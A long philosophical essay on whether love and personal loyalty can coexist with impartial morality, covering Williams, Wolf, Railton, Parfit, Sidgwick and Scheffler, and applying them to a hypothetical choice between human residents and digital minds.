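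Wolf thinks something is wrong even if the man deliberates on the quiet evening. He might tell his wife over dinner that he has considered the question and concluded that, other things being equal, he would be entitled to save her. Wolf prefers a lover who would be unlikely to deliberate about the case even as a hypothetical. She offers this as a personal ideal rather than a moral one. She would like to live up to it herself and hopes her children and friends will too.

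The reviewer replies that lovers sometimes need moral motivation to do what love requires. Panic can make a man run from an avalanche and leave his wife and children behind. Or he might be a trained rescuer whose wife is fifty metres away. He could reach her, but he reacts as he was trained to and runs to a stranger who is closer. It would be strange to tell him not to think about it afterwards.

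These men, though, are wondering whether they failed their wives, while Wolf's complaint is about a man who wonders whether he was allowed to prefer his. Even so, Wolf seems too hard on him. A philosopher who teaches the drowning case has to ask whether the rescue is permissible, and her husband needn't feel insulted. He would care more about whether she would let him drown if she concluded that it wasn't.

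### Love without permission

Wolf, more radically, defends a lover who might go ahead with a rescue even if he noticed that it was wrong. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Luck, Value, and Commitment*, a collection of essays on themes from Williams, she takes Williams to deny that we must be "unconditionally committed to acting within the bounds of morality". A man could have that commitment and still never think about permission, because he trusts himself to notice if a rescue would be wrong, and he would then hold back.

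Wolf draws on Williams's critique of the "morality system", a conception of morality that judges acts from an impartial standpoint and treats its requirements as binding whatever else is at stake. She accepts that there are impartial requirements but denies that they always come first. A person's family may be what makes her want to go on living, and if acting for their sake conflicts with morality, Wolf doesn't see why morality must take priority.

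The reviewer calls this an unstable hybrid. If Wolf is willing to deny that morality always comes first, she could also deny that it is impartial. Loyalty to one's wife might itself be a moral consideration, and a man who saved her might not be acting immorally even if that left other people worse off. This would make the husband's choice easier, but it wouldn't answer Wolf's question. A morality that included loyalty could still forbid some rescues, and he would have to decide whether to obey it.

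### Conscience in the background

Defenders of impartial morality usually reply that it can regulate the husband's love without entering his thoughts. Marcia Baron, whom Callcut quotes, says that someone who acts from duty always acts on the condition that the act isn't morally wrong. Peter Railton makes a similar reply for consequentialists. The husband can therefore save his wife simply because he loves her, provided he wouldn't have done it if it had been wrong. Similarly, a woman buying her husband a birthday present doesn't think about whether to steal it, but she wouldn't, and nobody thinks she loves him less for that.

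Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, tries to defend Williams's problem against replies of this kind. He thinks Kantians have mostly answered a question about how to think in emergencies, whereas Williams was asking how a moral theory could become part of a recognisably human life, and what authority it would have there. Under Baron's condition, the husband would give way to morality, but that doesn't explain why a man whose marriage is his main reason for living should let a principle override it.

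This seems a fair challenge to a theory that comes to him from outside. But the husband may already have a conscience, care about strangers too, and want to be someone his wife can respect, so his love may have limits that don't come from philosophy. The woman buying the present refrains from stealing it because she recognises, without needing a theory, that the shopkeeper has a claim to his goods. The reply therefore defends ordinary decency better than it defends Sidgwick's standpoint. It shows that love is compatible with a veto, but not that the veto should depend on the greatest total of wellbeing.

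J. David Velleman, another Kantian, thinks that love and morality don't conflict. In his view, love responds to the value that everybody has as a rational being. It differs from respect because it disarms our emotional defences, and that takes a person in the flesh, with a particular way of wearing a hat or sipping tea. But what we love is the value that these habits express. Callcut points out that the stranger is a rational being too, so love gives the husband just as much reason to save the stranger as to save his wife. Velleman has to say that the man should save his wife for reasons that "have nothing essentially to do with love", such as the couple's commitments to each other. Callcut thinks this comes close to refuting the theory.

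Kantians are still working on the problem. Lord (2026) proposes an account of love meant to vindicate common sense about partiality where other Kantian accounts don't. *The 'One Thought Too Many' Problem and Reasons for Exemption* argues that the husband isn't morally responsible for the stranger's death. That argument would be worth offering to the stranger's family, but it doesn't settle whether the husband's love should depend on such an argument.

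### A hundred strangers

Fried's case is easy because hardly anybody thinks the husband should let his wife drown. Suppose instead that he can save either her or a hundred strangers. Callcut discusses a similar choice in which the husband is the ship's captain, whose duty to treat his passengers equally forbids him to abandon a large group to save her. Callcut finds it neither realistic nor attractive to think that the captain's devotion to his wife extends only as far as his duty allows. If Callcut is right, love and morality can really conflict, though it doesn't follow that the captain should save her.

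Troy Jollimore, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), thinks a husband should find his wife's danger so important that it "simply drives everything else from his mind". Raja Halwani replies that this "sounds terrible". With a hundred people in the water, Halwani seems right. A man who rescued his wife and only afterwards noticed the others would frighten most people, perhaps including his wife. If he saw them and saved her anyway, many people would forgive him, and some would have done the same, but he would owe the others' families more of an explanation than "she's my wife".

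The husband therefore does not have one thought too many when he asks how many other people are drowning, whether he asks on deck or at home. This counts against the view that a good lover never thinks about what morality allows. It gives much less support to the point of view of the universe, from which two strangers with lives as good as his wife's would outweigh her. He can believe that he ought to let her drown to save enough other people without believing that two are enough.

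### A murderer in the family

Suppose the husband knows that his wife once murdered someone. Many people would still understand if he saved her before the stranger. People often still love a spouse after such a discovery, and her crime is not why the stranger is in the water.

Wolf's own example is more troubling. A woman hides her son from the police after he commits a crime, which we can suppose is murder, and an innocent man goes to prison in his place. Wolf thinks it "positively reasonable" for the woman to hesitate to do what morality requires, because her son gives her life so much of its meaning. She may even deserve as much admiration as a mother who turns her son in.

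The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this appealing, but thinks the appeal comes from a flattering picture of motherhood. Wolf's mother is a martyr who agonises over her decision and would go to hell for her son. A selfish mother might hide him only to spare herself the pain of losing him. Some readers may feel that even the martyr should worry less about her own salvation and more about the man in prison.

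The prisoner has the strongest complaint. The mother helps to put him in a cell, whereas the husband on the ship fails to rescue a stranger. Her love may make us slow to condemn her, but it gives the prisoner no reason to accept his sentence. People don't need permission to love someone, but they may well need it for what they do to others on that person's behalf. If so, Wolf is right that love doesn't depend on moral approval, and so is Baron that a good person's love has moral limits.

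### "It would be permissible to save us"

Suppose the settlement could run digital minds instead of supporting people, and an adviser tells the residents that they may stay because they would use only a tiny share of the energy, so impartial morality permits it. A resident who wants the settlement to continue because these are her people might feel much as the wife would if she overheard Fried's argument. The adviser is prepared to save them because it is permissible, and he may withdraw the permission if next year's figures are different.

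Williams's argument partly supports her. She can care whether humanity continues without waiting for the adviser's calculation, just as the husband can care whether his wife drowns without consulting Fried. But nobody loves humanity as they love a spouse. Callcut argues that we love people partly for their distinctive features, including their history. Humanity is mostly people she will never meet, and it includes the stranger the husband left in the water. If her love is for particular people, a gradual replacement might let every one of them live a full life.

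There may be a wider kind of love. Wolf, in an essay on the film *The Philadelphia Story*, compares loving a person to loving the world, including people who don't deserve it, and perhaps even to loving chocolate and basketball. Velleman's theory would also make every human being a fitting object of love. But he thinks love responds to rational nature, which humanity's successors might also have. Love for all human beings on this basis would also extend to rational machines, so it would give her no reason to prefer the humans.

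She might do better to compare humanity to her grandmother's language. People can be attached to a language, and grieve when it dies, without having met most of its speakers. Much of what they care about is its history. Such an attachment could be central to her life even though it isn't love for a person. She would still have to show how it differs from the registrar's loyalty to his race.

Her situation also differs from the husband's. He has a few seconds, whereas people who decide about replacement will have years and, like the captain, will be acting for everyone else. Nobody would accuse a parliament of having one thought too many for asking whether a policy was permissible. And if digital minds already existed and needed the settlement's energy to survive, 120 of them would die for each human being it supported. The resident could still say "these are my people", but she would have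 to think about the 120 first.

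## Trying the first reply: partial motives under an impartial standard

A parliament may have to ask what would be best overall, but few people would want a husband who constantly asked that. The best-known consequentialist reply to this objection is Railton's (1984). *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* argues that a man can look after his wife simply because he loves her and still live by an impartial standard.

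### John and Juan

Railton describes a husband, John, who notices what his wife Anne needs and goes out of his way to provide it. When a friend praises him, John says that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so. He adds that he knows Anne better than anyone, that he is so fond of her that helping her is no great burden, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of the ones they love. Anne would probably be hurt to hear this, even if it is all true. John talks as though his knowledge and affection made him the most suitable person to assign to her, and the fact that she is Anne is not by itself a reason for him to help.

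One way to help John is to change what he cares about while leaving him a utilitarian. *The Alienation Objection*, an entry in an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls this the "subsumption strategy". John's concern for everyone's good can include a direct concern for particular people, such as Anne. This makes John warmer, but Anne may also have hoped that he cared more about her than about other people.

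Railton prefers to change John's motives. The second husband in his examples, Juan, answers the same compliment by saying, "I love Linda. I even like her." He says that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. When his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in greatest need. He adds that one can't always put family first. Juan can defend his marriage on moral grounds, but those grounds aren't why he looks after Linda.

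Juan's motives meet what Railton calls a *counterfactual condition*. He usually acts for Linda's sake, but he "would seek to lead a different sort of life" if he thought his own morally indefensible, which for a consequentialist means not for the best. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. When a coach tells the player to care more about the game itself, he comes to love it and plays better. He would have given up the experiment if he had started losing, and he needn't hide this from himself, but he no longer thinks about the score on court.

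Railton argues that Juan can still value Linda as more than a means to a better world, because "contingency is not expendability." He distinguishes the strength of a commitment from its structure. Linda is an end for Juan if she gives him reasons to act that don't depend on some further purpose. Those reasons needn't outweigh all others. If they had to, nobody could be committed to both a wife and a child, because in a conflict at most one of them could come first.

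Railton explains the theory behind Juan with two definitions. *Subjective consequentialism* is a decision procedure on which, whenever we have a choice, we should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. *Objective consequentialism* is a criterion of rightness on which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however we come to choose it. A sophisticated consequentialist accepts the criterion and uses whatever ways of thinking help her to meet it. She may train herself to act in emergencies without calculating, much as a tightrope walker learns not to think about how important it is to concentrate.

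### A visit or a well

Juan and Linda work in different places and meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque, but he goes to see Linda instead.

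Railton gives no figures, but some invented ones help illustrate his argument. Suppose a visit produces 10 units of wellbeing and a donation 30, and Juan chooses between them four times a year. While he is devoted to Linda, he does 500 units of good a year in the rest of his life. If he were detached enough to send the money, he would also be more cynical and self-centred, and would do only 300 units in the rest of his life.

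| Juan's character | Good from the four choices | Good from the rest of his life | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted, and visits Linda | 40 | 500 | 540 |
| Detached, and sends the money | 120 | 300 | 420 |
| Devoted, but sends the money | 120 | 500 | 620 |

It would be best if Juan were devoted to Linda and still sent the money instead of visiting her, but Railton assumes that people can't adjust their characters so finely. Of the characters Juan could actually have, the one that does the most good is the devoted one that leads him to visit. Each visit is still wrong, because he could have done 20 units more good that day by sending the money. Railton explains that "wrong" means only that a better act was available, and that Juan may deserve no blame. A consequentialist can therefore tell Juan that he shouldn't have visited but should keep the character that led him to do so.

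If each donation did more than 60 units of good, the detached character would do more good overall, even allowing for the cynicism, and Juan would have to try to become less devoted. The result also depends on how detachment would affect Juan. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, discusses Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Nader's co-workers say he has very few close relationships, yet he had worked for the common good for more than fifty years without burning out. If detachment would harm Juan as little as it seems to have harmed Nader, Juan has no consequentialist excuse for the train fare.

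### Would Linda mind?

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. On their view, whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions under which people would enter or leave it, which they call its *governing conditions*. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, recount Cocking and Oakley's example of an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to further his career. He no longer thinks about his career when they are together, but he would end the friendship if it stopped being useful. Most people would say that he isn't much of a friend. Juan would leave Linda if their marriage stopped being for the best, so the marriage seems provisional too, even if that never happens.

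But people can have conditions for leaving a friendship without spoiling it. Most of us would drop a friend who turned out to be a serial killer. Baker and Maguire also imagine an epidemiologist, in the days before long-distance communication, who may have to go overseas indefinitely at short notice to treat a rare disease. She and her friend won't buy a house together, but they can still be real friends. The ambitious philosopher probably puts people off because he would leave for his own advantage, whereas Juan would leave because others needed him more. Linda may have married Juan partly because he is that kind of man.

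The epidemiologist would leave to save lives, though, whereas strict consequentialism would require Juan to change his life for any improvement at all. If the detached character produced 541 units a year and the devoted one 540, Juan would have to try to care less about Linda. Baker and Maguire find this sort of demand alienating even when nobody else's feelings are involved. Their example is someone whose main hobby is chess but who would produce slightly more value by gardening, because other people could enjoy the garden.

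Kapur (1991) argues in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best* that Juan's position is logically inconsistent, even if he is comfortable with it. Loving a friend as an end means valuing her beyond what she contributes to other things, but Juan has to think that he places a special value on Linda only so long as doing so promotes the overall good. Kapur imagines that a friendship between members of two hostile religious camps leads to violence. If ending the friendship would do more good, she says, a consequentialist has no moral reason even to hesitate.

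This confuses why Juan values Linda with when he would stop. Kapur herself allows that the overall good may sometimes override a friendship, so the friends she approves of would also leave under some conditions. Unlike Railton, she holds that the friend's moral claim remains even when it is overridden. Railton can say that something of value is lost, because he counts goods such as solidarity alongside happiness, but he can't give Juan's marriage more weight than a stranger's. Their disagreement is about whether Linda has a special claim on Juan, and he could love her even if he denied that she has one.

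Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, tries to make Railton's condition less threatening. Someone who was ready to end any friendship that became less than optimal would make her friends uneasy and lose what makes friendship worth having. A consequentialist should therefore have a general disposition to be a friend, and apply the condition to that disposition rather than to each friendship. In an example of Mason's that Woodcock describes, Sam catches a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar, so he should stop having friends. Except in cases like that, a consequentialist need not consider whether to give up the disposition.

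Card (2004) objects that on Mason's account I couldn't leave a friend who was drawing me into crime and drugs unless I gave up friendship as such. Woodcock agrees, and adds the case of a friend who wants help embezzling money. He thinks a consequentialist needs loyalties firm enough for ordinary life and the judgment to recognise the rare occasion when she should "pull the ripcord". Similarly, a good soldier has learned to obey without question but must still notice the order she ought to refuse. Woodcock offers no formula for recognising these occasions, and says there can't be an easy one. The consequentialist criterion itself would give her a reason to pull the ripcord on nearly every evening she spent with a friend.

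Railton's defenders seem to have the stronger argument about love. Most people would leave someone they love under some circumstances, and that doesn't mean they love them any less. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, says that the theory encourages its reasonable adherents to be "tremendously good friends". But Linda might accept that Juan's love is real and still want to know how likely he is to leave.

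### Loyalty to humanity

An impartialist can say about humanity much of what Juan says about marriage. People who care whether humanity continues have a motive to prevent wars and epidemics, and to look after things they won't live to use. Railton notes that posterity figures in our thinking in ways we seldom put into words. When some people imagine that mankind will soon destroy itself, they feel that everything would lose its point, rather than deciding to enjoy themselves in the meantime. So an impartialist may well want people to be loyal to humanity for its own sake, without constantly checking whether their loyalty does good.

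This approval has a limit in the settlement, which has enough energy for 1,000 people or 120,000 digital minds. Suppose the residents' loyalty to humanity accounts for 100 of their 1,000 units of wellbeing each year. Over a century it contributes 10,000 units. If it then leads them to refuse to make way for the digital minds, the refusal loses 119,000 units in the first year alone. Juan's devotion was worth having because each visit lost only 20 units and the rest of his life made up for it, but nothing else the residents do could make up for their refusal.

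The condition on Juan's love concerns something remote, and he may never have to think about it. But the condition on loyalty to humanity is that nothing better could take humanity's place, and someone who recommends replacement denies that. If that person is right, a sophisticated consequentialist stops approving of the loyalty just when the residents need her support. Otherwise, the consequentialist case for replacement has already failed, and they don't need her support.

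Railton had some reason not to worry about this in 1984. He says his standard wouldn't require most people to lead intolerable lives, because in practice the greatest good amounts to the best possible lives for as many people as possible. He makes an exception for "empirically unrealistic cases, such as utility monsters". The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would make such cases realistic, so Railton's reassurance would no longer apply to human beings.

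Mason's version doesn't help the residents much either. They might say that their loyalty to humanity is part of a general disposition to stand by their families, towns and countries, and that this disposition does good overall. This argument works for friendship because one harmful friendship matters little beside all the good ones the disposition makes possible. But if humanity ends, its families, towns and countries end too, and the disposition can do no more good. Replacement is therefore more like Sam's disease than one harmful friendship.

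A more promising defence is that people who think replacement would be better are likely to be mistaken, so it is safer for everyone to refuse. On the settlement's figures, ordinary doubt about whether the successors would feel anything is too weak to support this, but an even chance that they would be miserable is enough. That is a good reason to keep refusing while nobody can tell happy machines from miserable ones, but it would weaken as people learned to tell them apart.

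Someone who recommends replacement could also borrow a reply Railton makes to Williams. Railton thinks protecting people's deepest projects would unduly favour those who are comfortable with the way things are. Many men had to give up such projects when women began to demand equality, and that was no reason to refuse the women. But those women already existed and were living with the old arrangements, and the men could find other things to live for. In the settlement, the digital minds don't exist yet, and the new order has no place for the residents. Railton says people can change their values and practices without losing the basis of meaningful lives only if certain essential conditions continue to hold. He mentions the uprooting of tribal peoples as a case where those conditions failed, "with devastating results".

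### A loyalty she cannot give up

A resident might accept Railton's criterion, come to believe that replacement would be best, and find that she can't stop being loyal to humanity. Whether she then acts wrongly depends on what she means by "can't". Railton counts an act as available to someone if she would succeed in doing it if she tried. Juan could write the cheque, but given his character, he won't try. If the resident is like him, she could vote for replacement, but she will vote against it. A consequentialist would have to say that she acts wrongly, but might not blame her, since for most of her life a loyal character was the best she could have had.

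If the resident would fail to give up her loyalty even if she tried, then giving it up isn't one of her options, and she does nothing wrong by keeping it. But this excuses less than she might hope. A father who can't bring himself to hold his daughter still for an injection can usually leave the room and let the nurse do it. Similarly, the resident can probably stay at home on the day of the vote without caring any less about humanity.

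Railton makes a larger concession in a footnote. Doing what is right may sometimes conflict with a person or project that someone "simply could not go against without devastating the self". In such a case, he says, refusing to do what is right is still morally wrong, but it may be the most reasonable choice. So the resident could agree that replacement is right by the consequentialist criterion and reasonably refuse to take part. Her neighbour, who is only mildly attached to humanity, couldn't justify refusing on this ground.

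The concession also doesn't protect the loyalty itself after she is gone. Railton thinks we should develop and encourage the characters that do the most good. So once replacement was in prospect, an impartialist would have reason to stop parents and schools from passing on loyalty to humanity. If that succeeded, the present residents' grandchildren wouldn't mind being replaced. The residents themselves could keep their loyalty and grieve, but even if each of the 1,000 lost the equivalent of twenty good years to grief, the digital minds would make up the loss in about two months.

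## Trying the second reply: a theory that tells people not to believe it

Railton's Juan can love Linda for her own sake, but he still believes he ought to live in whatever way is for the best. Perhaps that belief does harm too, by making people colder or giving them an excuse for lies and broken promises. A consequentialist would then have a reason to want people to stop believing in consequentialism. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that this need not count against the theory.

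### Pure do-gooders

Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them do worse at achieving those aims than they otherwise would. His simplest example, about self-interest, is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books and often works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If her good consists in happiness, she is better off being someone who sometimes acts against her own good.

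Something similar may be true of consequentialism when many people follow it. Parfit describes *pure do-gooders*, who are disposed always to do whatever would make the outcome best. He thinks a world full of them would probably be worse than a world of people with certain other motives, even if the do-gooders never made a mistake. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also make mistakes. Someone who wants another person dead finds it easy to believe the death would be for the best, so it is safer if people are strongly disposed not to kill, even when they think killing would do good.

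None of this makes consequentialism inconsistent. If being a pure do-gooder has bad effects, a consequentialist ought not to be one. But the effects may be different when one person is a pure do-gooder than when everyone is. Since most people aren't, and there is a great deal of preventable suffering, Parfit thinks it might be best if a few people lived as pure do-gooders, even if they had to give up most of what would make them happy.

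### Clare

Clare is a consequentialist who loves her child. She gives her child some benefit when she could have given much greater benefits to a stranger in need. This is wrong on her own theory, as Juan's visits to Linda were, but it would also be wrong for her to get rid of the love that led to it. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing*. Clare isn't a bad person for acting as she did, and she needn't feel remorse or even intend to act differently next time.

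In a harder version, Clare can save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers, and she saves her child. This time it might have been better overall if she had never loved the child. Parfit thinks she is still blameless, because she had no reason to expect such a choice and couldn't have stopped loving the child in time to help the strangers. Like Railton, he thinks people can't make their love stop whenever more lives are at stake elsewhere.

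Parfit argues that Clare can be wrong to act on her love even if she ought to keep it. Many people will disagree, so he gives an example involving blackmail. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man agrees to be filmed doing something obscene. The criminal will later threaten to ruin the man's career with the film unless he helps with minor crimes. The man ought to allow the filming, since it saves his children, although he knows that it will lead him to do wrong. When he later helps with a crime just to protect his career, he still acts wrongly.

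This shows that it can be right to acquire a disposition and wrong to act on it. It doesn't show that Clare acts wrongly. We think helping with crimes is wrong whatever we think of consequentialism, but Parfit accepts that people who aren't consequentialists will probably see nothing wrong in what Clare does. It is also unclear what difference the verdict makes to her, since she need only believe that she acted wrongly, without feeling guilty or trying to do better.

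### Two hats

Hare thought that people could live with a belief of this kind if they kept it for times of calm reflection. He called their thinking at these times *critical*, and it includes deciding what to do when two everyday principles conflict. The rest of the time they think at the *intuitive* level, where they simply follow the principles and feel bad when they break them. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, calls theories like Hare's *indirect*, meaning that everybody may know the fundamental principle, even if they seldom use it to decide anything. He distinguishes them from *esoteric* theories, which imply that some people shouldn't believe them at all.

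So Hare doesn't have to deceive anyone, but he still has to answer Williams's complaint that nobody can keep the theorist in herself apart from the person whose feelings she is theorising about. Goldstick (2002), in *The 'Two Hats' Problem in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks a person can do this. He thinks a conscience made up largely of firm duties will probably produce the best results, though he admits that having one while believing in consequentialism is painful and "a counsel of imperfection at best". But he argues that it needn't be impossible, inconsistent or even self-deceptive, as long as moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. This condition presumably matters because a person's feelings don't always match her beliefs. Someone who knows that flying is safe can still be terrified on a plane, and Clare could similarly feel bound by a promise that she believes she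 should break.

Jollimore (2003), in *Goldstick on the 'Two Hats' Problem*, doubts that a consequentialist could set out to become like the nervous passenger. The passenger didn't choose her fear, whereas a consequentialist is supposed to cultivate feelings she knows will sometimes lead her to do what she thinks is wrong. Goldstick had answered that people who believe in strict duties must also accept some division in their minds. Jollimore replies that they have to accept it only when duties genuinely conflict, and that traditional consequentialism doesn't recognise such conflicts.

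People do manage something close to what Goldstick describes. A defence lawyer may fight hard for a client she thinks is guilty, because she believes trials work better when each side has an advocate. Unlike the lawyer, though, Clare thinks she is doing wrong, and she can't leave her role at the end of the working day. Goldstick is probably right that a person could live this way, but Williams would still want to know why she should, if the only reason comes from a theory she has to keep out of her mind for most of the day.

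### Better not believed

It might be easier for Clare if she stopped believing the theory. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone ought to bring themselves to believe some other theory. Consequentialism could be self-effacing if, for instance, people stole less when they thought stealing was wrong in itself. They would then have to acquire that belief and forget why. Parfit suggests that we might all be hypnotised, bring up the next generation differently, and hide what we had done from future historians.

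A self-effacing theory can still be true. Parfit imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is correct and makes anyone who believes it do badly by its standards. If the correct theory forbids deception, people who believe it become more deceitful. They would do better not to believe it, but Satan's interference is no evidence against the theory.

A belief also doesn't become true because it is useful. In another of Parfit's stories, he is stranded on an island with a man who owns a bomb, always carries out his threats, and has enslaved him by threatening to set it off. Parfit frees himself by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and letting the man see that he believes it. One day the man forgets about this belief and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit ignores the threat and they both die. It was rational for him to acquire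 the belief, but still irrational to die for a coconut. Similarly, an impartialist might encourage people to believe that humanity has special importance because the belief does good, but that wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true.

Some philosophers think morality is different, because they regard moral principles as rules that people make, or would make, for living together. John Rawls held that everybody must be able to accept such principles and acknowledge them to each other in public. If he is right, a self-effacing moral theory can't be correct. Parfit leaves this question open, partly because he doubts that consequentialism would be completely self-effacing.

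Williams objected that a utilitarianism nobody believed would no longer determine anything about how people think. Parfit replied that it would have determined a great deal. If everyone once believed it, changed their beliefs because of it, and now lives as well as possible as a result, the theory has been very effective.

This is true of the past, but these people can't consult a theory they have forgotten. Parfit himself notes that new technology might turn their new morality into a harmful one that made nuclear war more likely, for example, and they would not know that they should revise it. He therefore suggests that a few people should go on believing in consequentialism and preserve convincing evidence of what the rest did to themselves.

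Parfit seems right that this doesn't refute consequentialism, but Williams also seems right that something is lost. A theory that nobody should believe or act on may still rank outcomes correctly, but it is no longer advice to anyone. Someone who hears that impartial morality requires her to accept humanity's replacement can therefore ask whether she is one of the people who ought to believe that. If she isn't, then by impartial standards whoever told her acted wrongly and she would do best to forget it.

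### Sidgwick's secrets

If only a few people should believe the theory, they will need to keep it from everyone else, an arrangement Williams called Government House utilitarianism. Sidgwick reaches this conclusion gradually, starting with a man who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. The man's reasons apply to everybody, so he can be glad if everybody does the same. Other exceptions do no harm only while they are rare, just as a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army might break. One person may choose celibacy, for example, because there is no danger that everyone will.

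Lying is harder to excuse in this way. People would still want to marry even if they all knew that celibacy was permissible, but Sidgwick thinks they would become less reluctant to lie if they all knew that lying was permissible. Someone who tells an exceptional lie therefore depends on other people's belief that such lies are wrong. It may be best if A does something right and B, C and D blame him for it. A utilitarian shouldn't really share their disapproval, but he may have good reason not to correct it.

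This easily leads to the view that some acts are right only if nobody finds out, and that people should keep quiet about the existence of such acts. Sidgwick, who explained this in print, thought such cases were rare, because a conscientious person can seldom be sure that he won't weaken a useful rule, and because secrecy is bad for his own habit of telling the truth. In a society of enlightened utilitarians, he adds, this "swarm of perplexities and paradoxes would vanish", since nobody would have reason to expect others to follow different principles.

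De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him with examples in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish translation of their 2010 English paper. In one, a soldier has deserted, and the penalty is always life imprisonment. He begs for mercy because he has two small children. The general can trust the one or two people who know what happened, so he gives the soldier duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. Other fathers might desert too if the story got out, but if it stays secret, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also think that the surgeon in the transplant case would act rightly if perfect secrecy were certain. But it never is, and doctors are prone to arrogance, so nobody should advise a real surgeon to do it, even in private.

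Brad Hooker's own theory judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. His reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be fit to be "widely known and explicitly recognized", so that people can teach them to children and use them to justify their actions to others. He had already described Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic duplicity that would be wrong even if it did the most good.

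De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that making publicity part of the definition of morality avoids the question. Whether the general did right is clearly a moral question, and a definition can't settle it. The general can also agree that any other general should do the same if the secret is equally safe. They point out that Hooker allows people to break rules to prevent a disaster, and preventing one may require duplicity. If soldiers who judge for themselves when to retreat always run too soon, their country may depend on a rule never to retreat without orders. A clever soldier might see that his unit's position is hopeless and escape while his comrades obey the rule. When a television reporter asks the survivor why he left, Hooker's exception might oblige him to lie.

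They win the argument about definitions. But their example is less harmless than it looks, because another deserter, with no children or with too many witnesses, is serving a life sentence for the same offence. They also say that disliking their conclusion is a healthy reaction, since it is better if the public condemns secrecy. That may be so, but readers would dislike their conclusion just as much if it were false.

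De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that utilitarians should usually be open, because people who share a public code trust each other more, open discussion exposes mistakes, and elites are good at persuading themselves that their privileges benefit everyone. The only secret they seem to recommend in practice is a mild one. They think people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but that telling them to give a tenth of their income may do more good. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan reprints an interview in which Singer says he would tell the truth to anyone who thought it through and asked why the figure wasn't higher. When the interviewer, Joe Walker, asks for a historical example of a noble lie that worked, Singer is sure there must be some but can't think of one on the spot, and mentions the invasion of Iraq as one that went badly wrong.

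### Who should know about replacement

An impartialist who wants people to be loyal to humanity because that loyalty does good might decide that they should also believe that humanity matters specially. If everyone, including her, came to believe this and forgot why she had encouraged it, humanity would be fairly safe from her theory, because the settlement's residents would refuse to make way for digital minds and nobody would remember why an impartialist might object. But by her present standards, their refusal would be the sort of disaster that worried Parfit. So she has a reason to make sure that a few people remember the impartialist's objection.

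What those few may do depends on whether they follow Parfit or Sidgwick. Parfit's guardians would present their evidence openly, and the residents could then argue with them. On Sidgwick's reasoning, they might do better to say nothing and prepare the machines in secret while the schools kept teaching loyalty to humanity.

A utilitarian has good reasons not to allow this. People deceive themselves about the benefits of what they already want to do, and the few who knew would probably be the ones building the machines. If they mistook machines that merely seemed happy for happy ones, nobody outside the group could correct them. Extinction also can't be undone, so the damage would not be limited as it is when a general pardons the wrong deserter. But these are all reasons to doubt that the few are right, and they matter less the more certain the few can be.

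Cholbi has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Moral theories impose burdens on people, and he thinks the people who bear a burden are usually the best judges of how heavy it is. They can be wrong, as Scrooge is about what ordinary morality requires of him, but nobody can justify the burden without hearing from them first. If some of them mustn't know about the theory, they can't testify about the burden it imposes, so the theory's defenders lack evidence they need.

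This is a good reason to consult the residents, but it may not change the result. Even if the planners badly underestimated what the residents would lose, the digital minds would soon make up the difference, just as they would make up for the residents' grief. The residents' testimony would matter more if it counted as giving or refusing consent, but Cholbi deliberately avoids relying on consent because a consequentialist wouldn't accept it.

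If the residents know that the people in charge agree with Sidgwick about secrecy, they also have little reason to trust a promise that there will always be room for human beings in the settlement. They would hear the same promise whether or not anyone meant to keep it. Singer says in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* that in a society where nearly everyone was a utilitarian, people could trust one another to do the most good. The residents could trust the people in charge to do that and still fear that it would leave no room for human beings.

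## Limiting the demand: Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative

Railton and Parfit try to make consequentialism easier to live with, but neither changes what makes an act right. On both views, Juan acts wrongly whenever he visits Linda instead of paying for the well, even if nobody should blame him. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) thinks the visits might not be wrong. He proposes an *agent-centred prerogative*, which permits people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, and so to do less good than they could.

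### Caring out of proportion

Scheffler begins with Williams's integrity objection, which he thinks needs repair. If Williams means that morality may never require people to give up their deepest projects, only an egoist can agree, because nearly every moral view requires this in bad enough circumstances. Scheffler thinks the real problem is that a consequentialist must give time and energy to her work or her marriage in strict proportion to the impartial good this does. People don't come to care about things that way, and a cellist, for example, cares about playing well far more than its impartial value would warrant.

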